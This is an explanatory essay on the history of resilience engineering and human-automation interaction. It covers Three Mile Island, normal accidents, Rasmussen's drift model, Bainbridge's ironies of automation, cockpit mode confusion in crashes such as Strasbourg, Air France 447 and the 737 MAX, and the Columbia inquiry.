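# Resilience engineering and what it implies for deploying autonomous AI

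## Accidents and automation before resilience engineering, 1979 to 1997

Resilience engineering is the study and design of systems that keep working under conditions their designers did not foresee. It took shape in the early 2000s around Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, and David Woods, an American who studies how people work with machines. Conventional safety work lists what could go wrong and adds a barrier or a rule for each item. Resilience engineers suspect that such a list is never complete, and they study what people and machines do when something happens that isn't on it.

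Companies now hand work to driverless cars and AI agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps with limited human direction), often with a person nearby to step in if something goes wrong. Nuclear plants, chemical works and airlines tried a similar arrangement decades earlier. Many of the ideas in resilience engineering began as attempts to explain why it worked less well than hoped. This section starts with a nuclear accident in Pennsylvania.

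### A light on a panel at Three Mile Island

Just after four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), a twelve-member inquiry led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, later reconstructed the next few hours almost second by second. The turbine shut down, as it should. The reactor's cooling water, which circulates in a separate loop under enough pressure to keep it from boiling, grew hotter and expanded. A relief valve opened on top of the pressurizer, the tank of water and steam that regulates pressure in that loop, which was also normal. Eight seconds in, the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction, though the fuel kept giving off heat. At 13 seconds, the pressure had fallen far enough that the relief valve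 should have closed, but it stuck open.

A light on the control panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The President's Commission found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, not whether the valve had closed. The Commission also noted that the plant had installed the light as a safety improvement after a relief valve stuck open there a year earlier.

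Water escaped through the valve for two hours and 22 minutes. Emergency pumps started automatically after two minutes, adding about 1,000 gallons a minute, which would have saved the core even with the valve open. About two and a half minutes later an operator, Edward Frederick, shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He did so because the level in the pressurizer, which the crew used to judge how much water the system held, was rising. Their instructors had taught them never to let the system fill completely, since pressure in a full system is hard to control. They did not realise that water in the reactor had started to boil and that the steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge read high even as the reactor lost water. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the twelve-foot core was uncovered.

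The plant's designers had built it to withstand disturbances, and it did so for 13 seconds before proving brittle. Brittleness is a sudden collapse of performance when events exceed the limits a system was built for. Designers and regulators had spent years analysing the worst equipment failure they could think of, a break in a huge pipe, and had given much less thought to small leaks. As a result, the control room was adequate for ordinary operation and very little else. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and operators had no way to silence the trivial ones. Several instruments ran off their scales, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind.

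Researchers in this field prefer to treat people and machines as one unit, a joint cognitive system, and to judge their combined performance rather than ask which of them failed. In this view, much of the trouble at Three Mile Island lay in the poor fit between the operators and the machine. The panel displayed pressure and temperature, which together determine whether water boils, but according to the President's Commission, nothing in the room directly showed whether the water was boiling. The operators had to work that out in their heads during the emergency, and they had no specific training on this danger.

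Another clue was the temperature of the drain pipe leading away from the relief valve, and it shows the gap between work-as-imagined (the job as managers and designers describe it) and work-as-done (the job as people actually do it). One written procedure said that a pipe temperature of 200°F indicated an open valve, and another said to close a backup valve, the block valve, once the pipe reached 130°F. According to these procedures, the leak should have been obvious. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the pipe was near 200°F even during normal operation. Following the procedure to the letter would have meant closing the block valve long before March 28, while experience at the plant would have taught operators to ignore the high temperature. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, recalled readings of around 230°F that morning and attributed them to leftover heat from when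 the valve had opened. The recorded temperatures went as high as 285°F.

Closing the block valve would have ended the leak at any time. For over two hours the crew lacked adaptive capacity, the potential to change what one does when plans, rules or models stop fitting events. It is uncertain what led them to close the valve at 6:22. A representative of the reactor's supplier asked about it during a conference call shortly after six. Frederick testified once that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and another time that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try. This is only one case, with conflicting testimony, but in two of the three versions the useful idea came from someone who had not spent the night working from the crew's first explanation.

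Other investigators blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the crew had turned a minor incident into a serious one, but it also found causes beyond the crew's actions. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which used a reactor from the same supplier. Operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps because the pressurizer level was rising. The consequences were minor because the reactor was running at 9 percent power and someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the supplier wrote a memorandum urging clear new instructions for operators, but none had reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident there, thirteen months after the memorandum. The commissioners were convinced that poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and unheeded warnings had made an accident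 like this one "eventually inevitable."

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

The commissioners had called an accident inevitable only under certain conditions, which better training and better control rooms would presumably remove. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought the problem went deeper. He recalled in "Normal Accidents", an article in The Montreal Review, that a 1979 position paper on Three Mile Island had led to his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. The book argued that some systems will produce serious accidents however well people run them, because of two properties of their structure.

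Interactive complexity means that parts of the system affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. At Three Mile Island, water had probably leaked into an air line that operated the valves of some purification equipment, and this set off the pump failure. Valves on the emergency feedwater lines happened to be closed, and a yellow maintenance tag covered one of the two indicator lights that would have shown this. Then the relief valve stuck. Each fault was small, and most had a backup, but no one had imagined them happening together.

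A tightly coupled system has little slack. *Normal Accidents*, a summary on AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site, explains that once a process in such a system has started, it must finish within a certain period. Complexity makes problems hard to diagnose, and tight coupling takes away the time to diagnose them. Perrow's theory requires both properties. An overview of the theory, also titled *Normal Accidents*, points out that a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled. If a teacher is absent, for example, someone can find a substitute. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow called accidents there "normal", meaning that they are built into the system's character, not that they are frequent.

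The theory also poses a dilemma for anyone managing such a plant, as a *Book Review* hosted by Ohio University explains. Operators need to act at once on their own judgement because interactions are unpredictable, but tight coupling requires central control because what one operator does immediately changes the situation for the others. An organisation good at one will tend to be bad at the other. Perrow concluded that if a system of this kind could also cause a catastrophe, perhaps it should not exist.

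A group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that seemed to manage the same problem. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded, moving deck. By Perrow's reasoning these operations should go badly wrong, and the researchers wanted to know why they mostly did not.

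Rochlin and colleagues had expected the ship to run by formal procedure, and they noted with some surprise how flexibly the crew behaved from day to day despite the steep hierarchy on paper. When the tempo rose, decisions moved to whoever was closest to the problem, and even the most junior sailor on the deck could halt flight operations on seeing a danger. This is a partial answer to Perrow's dilemma, since one organisation was switching between central and local control as conditions required. The crew also worked safely without a complete set of instructions. According to Rochlin and colleagues, the work was so complicated that no one, on or off the ship, could know every task. Crews wrote little of it down. When heavier and more capable aircraft arrived, there was no manual for fitting them into the routine, and crews could practise only at sea.

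The Berkeley researchers chose organisations for their good records and had no matched set of bad ones, so it is hard to tell which of the habits they saw made the difference. Roberts later acknowledged in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the project had studied subunits and not whole organisations. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argued in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the project's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Opportunities for practice also differ, since a carrier crew at sea rehearses its hardest task over and over, while a reactor crew may go a whole career without a serious leak. Perrow's position is weak in another way, because it is very difficult to refute. If normal accidents can be rare, a long safe record does not count against the theory, and almost any accident will turn out in hindsight to involve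 some interaction that nobody expected. The carrier study does at least show that structure alone does not determine the outcome.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

Perrow and the Berkeley group mostly described organisations as they found them. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen was more interested in how they change. He had worked for decades on industrial safety at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, first on control systems, then on operators, then on the managers and regulators above them. Inquiries into the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl had persuaded him that in each case a whole organisation had migrated toward the accident under pressure to save money, rather than separate errors coinciding by chance.

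Rasmussen's model treats all the ways people could do a job as a space with three boundaries. The business fails economically beyond the first, and the workload exceeds what the staff will accept beyond the second. The third marks the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which lie errors and accidents. Management pushes work away from the economic boundary by asking for efficiency, and workers push it away from the workload boundary by finding easier ways to do things. Everybody also varies their methods a little from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. The two steady pushes combine with this random variation to make work drift toward the third boundary, even if nobody is reckless.

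A company sees its costs every month and workers feel their workload every day, but the point at which work becomes unsafe is largely invisible, and good engineering can make it harder to see. Dangerous plants have several independent defences so that no single failure causes harm, so when someone lets one defence slip, nothing visible happens. How far a worker can safely go then depends on what people elsewhere have done to the other defences, which the worker cannot know. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. He traced the accident back through vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling and the crew's working patterns. People in each department were sensibly economising, and none of them could see the whole system. He argued that without the act that finally set the accident off, some other ordinary variation would very likely have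 done so later.

Instructions leave out local circumstances and are usually written for one task at a time, while workers juggle several. Rasmussen wrote that people never follow them to the letter, and he pointed out that civil servants can mount a strike simply by working to rule. Even nuclear operators modify their instructions, often for good reasons. An investigator will therefore nearly always find a violation close to the scene of an accident. Rasmussen was not surprised that reviews named human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 percent of cases.

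His advice followed from the model. Adding a wider safety margin may achieve little, because people adapt and use it up (his examples were radar on ships and anti-lock brakes on cars). Safety campaigns counter the drift only while they continue. He thought the most promising approach was to identify the boundaries, make them visible to the people who work near them, and let those people practise coping there.

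The model has been very influential, but Rasmussen put no numbers on the pressures or on the distance to the edge. All his cases are accidents, so it is easy to read a steady migration into events that might have looked like aimless wandering at the time. The remedy is also hard to apply. Rasmussen said that analysts could identify the limits of safe operation for tightly structured plants, but that doing so for looser kinds of work was still a research problem.

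### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already explained why giving people less to do tends to backfire, even though it is an obvious response when people drift and misread gauges. Her short paper, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), drew its examples mainly from factories and chemical plants, with some from cockpits.

Bainbridge began with the designer who considers the human operator unreliable and wants to eliminate him. She pointed out that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. More importantly, the designer cannot automate every task, so the operator has to do the rest. This leaves him with an arbitrary set of tasks, often with little support for doing them. Mainly, he has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

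Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while a novice overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. A former expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like the novice when taking over. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more than average skill. Researchers have since looked for a similar loss of skill among doctors who work with AI.

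Operators' knowledge decays along with their manual skills. People retrieve what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching does not replace. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Operators also need shorter-lived knowledge of what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do so and must make decisions with minimal information.

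Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research for the finding that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

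Her most serious objection applies even to an operator whose attention never lapses. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than the operator, weighing more factors by more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the computer was installed because human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Automatic control can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault, hiding it until it is too late to recover, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

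Bainbridge proposed several remedies. Where shutdown is simple and inexpensive, it should be automatic. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if engineers cannot make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Elsewhere, operators could run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or at least practise on simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies for solving problems. She found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. The most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may therefore require the most spending on training.

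The paper reports no experiment of its own. It argues from other people's studies, several of them small, and not all of them count against automation. Ephrath and Young found that people did better with manual control when managing a single simple control loop, but better with an autopilot in a busy simulated cockpit. Still, the argument has held up well. Strauch returned to it more than three decades later in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017).

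Bainbridge's argument also undermines the "Fitts list", a method engineers had long used to divide work between people and machines. Named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, it lists what each does well and assigns each task to whichever is better at it. Machines get the steady, fast, repetitive control, and people get the surprises. But the list treats human ability as fixed. Experienced operators are good at handling surprises largely because they run the plant on ordinary days, which maintains their skills and keeps them aware of the plant's state. If a machine takes over on ordinary days, operators gradually get worse at handling surprises. In Bainbridge's terms, automation takes away the easy parts of the job and can make the difficult parts more difficult.

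Automation also creates new work for operators. Ephrath reported a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. When a person and a computer share a job, the person has to know which parts the computer is handling at that moment, and how. Airline pilots later found this hard and made mode errors, which are actions that suit one setting of a machine but are taken while it is in another.

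## Automation surprises in the cockpit, 1989 to 2019

In the 1980s airlines began flying jets with "glass cockpits", in which screens replaced many dials and a computer called the flight management system could steer the aircraft through most of a trip. Pilots gave the system targets, such as an altitude or a speed, and chose a mode, which determined how the aircraft would reach them. The same knob or number could have quite different effects in different modes, which made mode errors possible.

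In 1980 Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, and Curry argued in *Flight-Deck Automation* that the question was now whether engineers should automate a cockpit task, not whether they could. Wiener later spent three years studying Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) reported that the pilots were generally enthusiastic but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors. He wrote that the questions they asked most often in these cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

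Researchers call the events that prompt such questions automation surprises. The automation does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, both then at Ohio State University, investigated their causes in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), starting from two of Wiener's figures. Among pilots with more than a year on the 757, about 55 percent agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand.

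Sarter and Woods asked 887 pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline to describe surprises they had experienced, and 135 replied. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. Others came from small omissions much earlier in the flight. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control held them at 29,000, and they did not correct the figure in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level. Its speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots by the time they worked out why. The computer then put the aircraft into a dive at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

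### What pilots missed in the simulator

A survey captures only what pilots notice and remember, and since only about 15 percent responded, it may overrepresent those who had a surprise to report. Sarter and Woods therefore also tested twenty airline pilots, who each flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 trainer. Fourteen were experienced on the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played both the other pilot and the air traffic controller. The researchers filled the flight with situations that had confused pilots in the earlier work, and asked the pilots questions along the way.

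Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. They did much worse in unusual situations. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the autothrottle, which moves the throttles automatically, drives the engines to takeoff power. If a pilot pulls the throttles back without switching off the autothrottle, the throttles will move forward again. Sixteen pilots did not mention switching it off, and one of the four who did thought it was just standard procedure and did not know the reason.

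The researchers also asked the pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode if a controller suddenly ordered a turn to avoid other traffic. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it, and seven knew none. Near the end of the flight, the simulator cut the glideslope, the radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway. The display indicated the loss only by removing some symbols, and some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking straight at the display.

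Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on the mode that would follow a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the groups clearly differed on only three tasks, and the aborted takeoff was not one of them. Sarter and Woods suspected that experienced pilots did not know where the gaps in their knowledge were. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant told them afterwards.

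The study shows that pilots can fly competently for years with large gaps in their understanding, because ordinary flights seldom expose those gaps. Its counts don't measure how often real flights go wrong. The researchers chose the trouble spots deliberately, they had no comparison group in older cockpits, and the pilots described the aborted takeoff without performing it. A pilot whose throttles crept forward might simply hold them back, as two of the participants proposed.

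Sarter later worked with Randall Mumaw of Boeing and Christopher Wickens of the University of Illinois to study where pilots look. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes their experiment with ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew the Boeing 747-400. The pilots made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a device tracked their eyes. At three points the experimenters put a false label on the mode display to see whether the pilot would notice.

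The results, published in 2007, indicated that pilots watched basic instruments such as speed and altitude far more than the mode labels, and often did not check that a mode they had selected had engaged. Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* gives the counts for one test, in which the aircraft was cruising in a mode called VNAV ALT and would not start down at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the correct mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked directly at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing, and seven apparently never looked. Many of the 16 were then surprised that the aircraft did not descend. Looking harder would not have helped the nine unless they also knew what the label implied.

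### How a crew loses track of the mode

Sarter and Woods traced these failures to several cockpit features that make one another worse. One is the large number of modes. The 737-300, for example, offered at least five ways to change altitude, each with its own rules.

The system also changes mode by itself, sometimes because it has reached a target and sometimes to protect the aircraft. For example, a pilot can command a climb at a fixed number of feet per minute. If the climb is too steep and the speed drifts out of range, the system switches to a mode that prioritizes speed, and the rate of climb can change dramatically without any pilot input.

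Feedback about all this is weak. A short label changes on one display, while the relevant targets may be on another display or several pages deep in a computer menu. In some aircraft, designers had also reduced or removed some older cues, such as throttles that visibly move when power changes.

Pilots need a good mental model of the machine to make up for weak feedback, but theirs was incomplete. Training had given them recipes for standard tasks, and afterward they tended to stick with a few familiar methods. This kept them out of trouble but prevented them from discovering gaps in their knowledge. Weak feedback made this worse, because a pilot who never sees why the machine did something cannot learn from it.

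Finally, the consequences can take a long time to appear. People make a mode error on a simple device by pressing the wrong thing, but with a flight management system, the error may be a failure to step in when the system minutes later does something nobody wanted.

The crash of an A320 at Bangalore in 1990 illustrates how an automatic mode change can surprise a crew. According to Sarter and Woods, the autopilot switched itself into a levelling-off mode when the aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude the pilot had selected. The pilot then selected a lower altitude. Usually this would only have changed the target, but in the levelling-off mode it triggered open descent, a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft keeps up its speed by descending. The crew discovered this about ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to regain enough thrust. Sarter and Woods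 inferred the pilot's beliefs from his actions, so their account of his beliefs is less certain than their account of the autopilot's behaviour.

Wiener called equipment of this sort "clumsy automation" because it helps most during the quiet parts of a flight and requires the most from the crew when they are already busy. He and his colleagues criticized how designers had fitted the pilot and the machine together, but did not conclude that airlines should remove the equipment. Wiener wrote in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that it worked as advertised and was highly reliable, and Woods and Sarter (1998) acknowledged gains in cost and safety in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Applications*.

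### Strasbourg, January 1992

On the evening of January 20, 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The crew had planned to approach one runway with instrument guidance and then land visually on another. Air traffic control told them this would mean a delay, so they accepted a different approach at short notice. That approach required a 3.3-degree descent. The aircraft instead descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard.

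The A320's pilots set the descent with one knob and read their setting in one window. A button switched the window between flight path angle mode, which used degrees, and vertical speed mode, which used feet per minute. The window showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33", while an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3".

At 140 knots, a typical approach speed for a jet of this size, a descent of 3,300 feet per minute is about four times as fast as a descent at 3.3 degrees. The rate of descent is the ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the descent angle. An aircraft at 140 knots covers about 14,200 feet of ground per minute, and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.058, so it should descend at roughly 820 feet per minute. *Facts Established by the Investigation* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration's English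 version of the French findings, gives a figure of approximately 800. A rate of 3,300 feet per minute at that speed corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees.

The aircraft began its descent at 5,000 feet and struck the mountain at 2,620. That descent would have taken about three minutes at 800 feet per minute, but only about 43 seconds at 3,300 feet per minute. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a case study of the accident, gives the actual time as approximately 45 seconds. About 30 seconds in, the captain said they needed to watch the descent. Fifteen seconds later, an automatic voice announced that the ground was 200 feet below.

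Mode error is an unproven explanation for the Strasbourg crash, although many retellings treat it as proven. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) concluded that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in vertical speed mode, while the cockpit recording suggested that the crew meant to descend at 3.3 degrees. The commission of investigation could not establish how this mismatch arose. The crew might have forgotten to change the mode, tried to change it and failed, or set the wrong number, and the commission considered some misunderstanding of this kind quite probable. It considered a fault in the button, or a corruption of the number between the window and the autopilot, very improbable. Investigators found no sign of such a fault in this aircraft, but they could not rule it out because anomalies in the same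 type of control unit had come to light some months after the crash.

Even if the crew did confuse the modes, that mistake alone would not have caused the crash. The two pilots had never flown together and had 162 and 61 hours on the A320. They barely talked and skipped several required callouts. The controller's directions had left them to one side of the approach path, so both were concentrating on steering back to it as the descent began. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when terrain gets dangerously close. French rules did not require one, and Air Inter had decided against it after an early version it tried in the 1970s gave many false alarms.

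Airbus later changed the display to show the same vertical speed as "-3300". The change requires no extra attention from pilots, and it would help whether or not this crew misread the display.

### Air France 447 and the 737 MAX

Automation confused the crews in three later disasters, but none happened simply because a pilot mistook one mode for another.

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, was crossing the Atlantic on the night of June 1, 2009 when ice blocked its speed sensors. Without reliable speeds, the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched from their normal mode to one without computer protection against a stall, in which the wings produce too little lift to hold the aircraft up. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes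 after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone aboard.

Mode error played a part, because holding the nose up is far less dangerous when the computers will prevent a stall. But the other pilot read the change of mode aloud soon after it happened, so the crew had not simply missed it. Their larger problem, which Bainbridge had described, was having to take over suddenly from a machine that had just failed. The feedback then became misleading. A stall warning sounded for almost a minute. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings behind the warning as invalid and silenced it, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed reading rose and the warning came back.

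In *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, Mumaw reviewed 46 airline accidents from 1998 to 2014 and found that in the vast majority, either no alert warned of the hazard or the alert did not help the crew enough.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes departed further from the pattern. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high relative to the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. The software pushed the nose down, stopped when the pilot countered it, and then pushed again. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times.

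The cockpit had no mode label for MCAS, and the Lion Air pilots did not know about the system because Boeing had left it out of the manuals. It also operated only when the pilots were flying by hand, when they would least expect a computer to move the controls. Boeing had assumed that a crew would recognise the symptoms as an older, familiar emergency and cut power to the motor involved. But the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off a stall warning and made the instruments disagree, which suggested several different problems at once.

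The Ethiopian crew flew after Boeing had told airlines about the problem, and they cut power to the electric trim. By then the aircraft was going so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. This is evidence against the theory that surprises come only from gaps in pilots' knowledge. Boeing's redesign compared two sensors and limited how often MCAS could act, which removed most of the need for pilots to diagnose a malfunction.

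### Searching for mode confusion by computer

Surveys and simulator studies find automation surprises after a system has been built. In the early 2000s, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, and the team of Asaf Degani at NASA and Michael Heymann at the Technion in Israel developed ways to look for them in a design before it is built.

An analyst first describes the machine as a set of states and the events that move it between them. The analyst then writes a second, simpler description of how the user believes the machine works, perhaps taken from the training manual. A program starts both in matching states and applies every possible event to the pair, then does the same to each resulting pair until no new pairs appear. Whenever the two differ on something important, the program reports the sequence of events that led there. This is a form of model checking,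 which engineers also use to find faults in computer chips.

In a much simplified version of the Bangalore sequence, the machine has three states: a normal descent with engine power holding the speed, levelling off, and open descent with the engines at idle. The pilot's model has only normal descent and open descent, and the only way to reach open descent in it is to pull a knob. The pilot's model must match the machine on whether the engines are holding the speed.

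| Event | Machine | Pilot's model | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Normal descent, engines hold the speed | Normal descent, engines hold the speed | Yes |
| Aircraft comes within 200 feet of the selected altitude | Levelling off, engines hold the speed | Still in normal descent | Yes |
| Pilot selects a lower altitude | Open descent, engines at idle | Normal descent to a new target | No |

The machine has three states and the pilot's model has two, so there are only six possible pairs, and the program finds the mismatch after two events. At the second row, the pilot can't yet feel anything wrong, but the next ordinary action will have an unexpected result. A real autopilot has far too many combinations to check by hand, so the search needs a computer.

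The designer can then try a repair and run the search again. Teaching pilots about the levelling-off state removes the mismatch only if the display lets them tell when the autopilot has entered that state. The designer could instead change the autopilot so that selecting an altitude never starts an open descent, which removes the mismatch without relying on pilots' memory.

Rushby showed in *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002) that model checking could rediscover a surprise researchers had already seen in simulated flights of the MD-88 airliner. The autopilot would prepare to level off at the chosen altitude, then cancel the level-off if the pilot adjusted the climb at the wrong moment. Degani and Heymann, in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), also searched for cases where the user expects a response that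 the machine will not give. Six of Sarter and Woods's 20 pilots wrongly expected a second press of the approach button to switch the approach mode off.

The comparison is weakest in its model of the user. Pilots differ from one another and from what their manuals describe, and the case of the nine 747 pilots who looked at the wrong label suggests that displaying a state does not ensure that anyone takes it in. The search also covers only what the analyst includes. It could have exposed the danger of MCAS if someone had modelled both the software and a faulty sensor, but Boeing's safety case failed because of its assumptions about both. The method works best as an early, low-effort check for surprises already present in the design's logic.

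### The dispute over complacency

Investigators often explain missed signals by naming a state of mind. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the Strasbourg commission gave as one cause that the crew had "relaxed their attention" while following the controller's directions. Others call a crew complacent, meaning that it trusted the automation too much to check it, or say that it had lost situation awareness, its grasp of what was going on.

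Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, and Erik Hollnagel criticized the habit of explaining pilots' errors with terms like complacency, their main example, in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argued that such terms replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into something more measurable. An investigator sees that a pilot missed a signal, concludes that the pilot was complacent, and then cites complacency as the reason for missing the signal. No evidence could count against an explanation like this. People also readily apply the terms to situations they were not devised or tested for.

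In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied by defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as ideas that researchers can measure separately from the outcome and use to make falsifiable predictions. To measure situation awareness, an experimenter can hide the display mid-flight and ask the pilot for an instrument's current value, a technique Mumaw and Billman also recommend. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had studied complacency in the early 1990s by having people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks by hand. Participants caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied, but this lapse did not appear when monitoring was their only task.

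That experiment answers the objection that the idea cannot be tested. It does not justify how accident reports use the word, because investigators usually have no measure of the crew's trust apart from the signal the crew missed. It is also hard to decide how much checking is enough. A pilot who rarely looks at a very reliable instrument may be dividing attention sensibly among many others, but will still miss the rare failure.

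Saying only that 16 pilots in the 747 study lost situation awareness would hide a difference between them. Overtrust might explain why seven apparently never looked at the mode label, but it does much less to explain why the other nine looked and did nothing. Better training on what the label means, or a display that spells out "will not descend", would help those nine more than a reminder to stay vigilant.

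Robert de Boer and Dekker tried to settle part of the argument with a survey of airline pilots, published in 2017 as *Models of Automation Surprise*. It compared two accounts. In the first, a surprise results from an individual's failure to monitor and understand the system properly. In the second, people always act on a working interpretation of events, and a surprise occurs when something contradicts it. The pilots' answers fitted the second account better. But a survey is likely to favour that account, because pilots can only recall surprises they noticed, and by definition they notice one when something contradicts their interpretation. It would miss the cases that worried Sarter and Woods most, in which a pilot has a mistaken idea of the machine but has not yet discovered the mistake in flight.

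## The founding of resilience engineering and the case for Safety-II, 2003 to 2022

In January 2003, NASA managers had two weeks to realise that they had misjudged the condition of the space shuttle Columbia. About 82 seconds after launch, insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the front edge of the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done, and some of them tried to get military cameras to photograph the wing in orbit. Managers let the requests drop. They thought of foam damage as something to repair between flights, and some believed that nobody could fix a damaged wing in space. On February 1, hot gas entered the wing through a hole as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere. The shuttle broke apart and all seven astronauts died.

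The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a 13-member inquiry led by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. During the inquiry, engineers fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel, making a hole about 16 inches across. Foam had come off the shuttle's external tank on most of the earlier flights for which NASA had usable pictures. The design rules did not allow this, but each safe landing made it look less dangerous. The Board listed "reliance on past success" among the agency's faults, along with barriers to sharing safety information and an informal chain of command that bypassed the rules.

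### Sacrifice decisions

David Woods, who had studied automation surprises with Nadine Sarter, advised the Board on how organisations make decisions. In Ohio State University's *"Hindsight Bias" Could Hide Real Lessons of Columbia Accident Report* (2003), he warned that people might misread the Board's conclusions because they already knew how the flight had ended. The managers saw the foam strike as one familiar item among many, although it seems an obvious alarm to anyone who knows about the hole.

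Woods's 2006 chapter *How to Design a Safety Organization* used the Columbia accident as a test case for a new approach. NASA was under pressure to be "faster, better, cheaper" and had poor feedback about its shrinking safety margins, so managers accepted larger and larger risks without meaning to. An earlier inquiry into a series of failed Mars missions had found much the same pattern.

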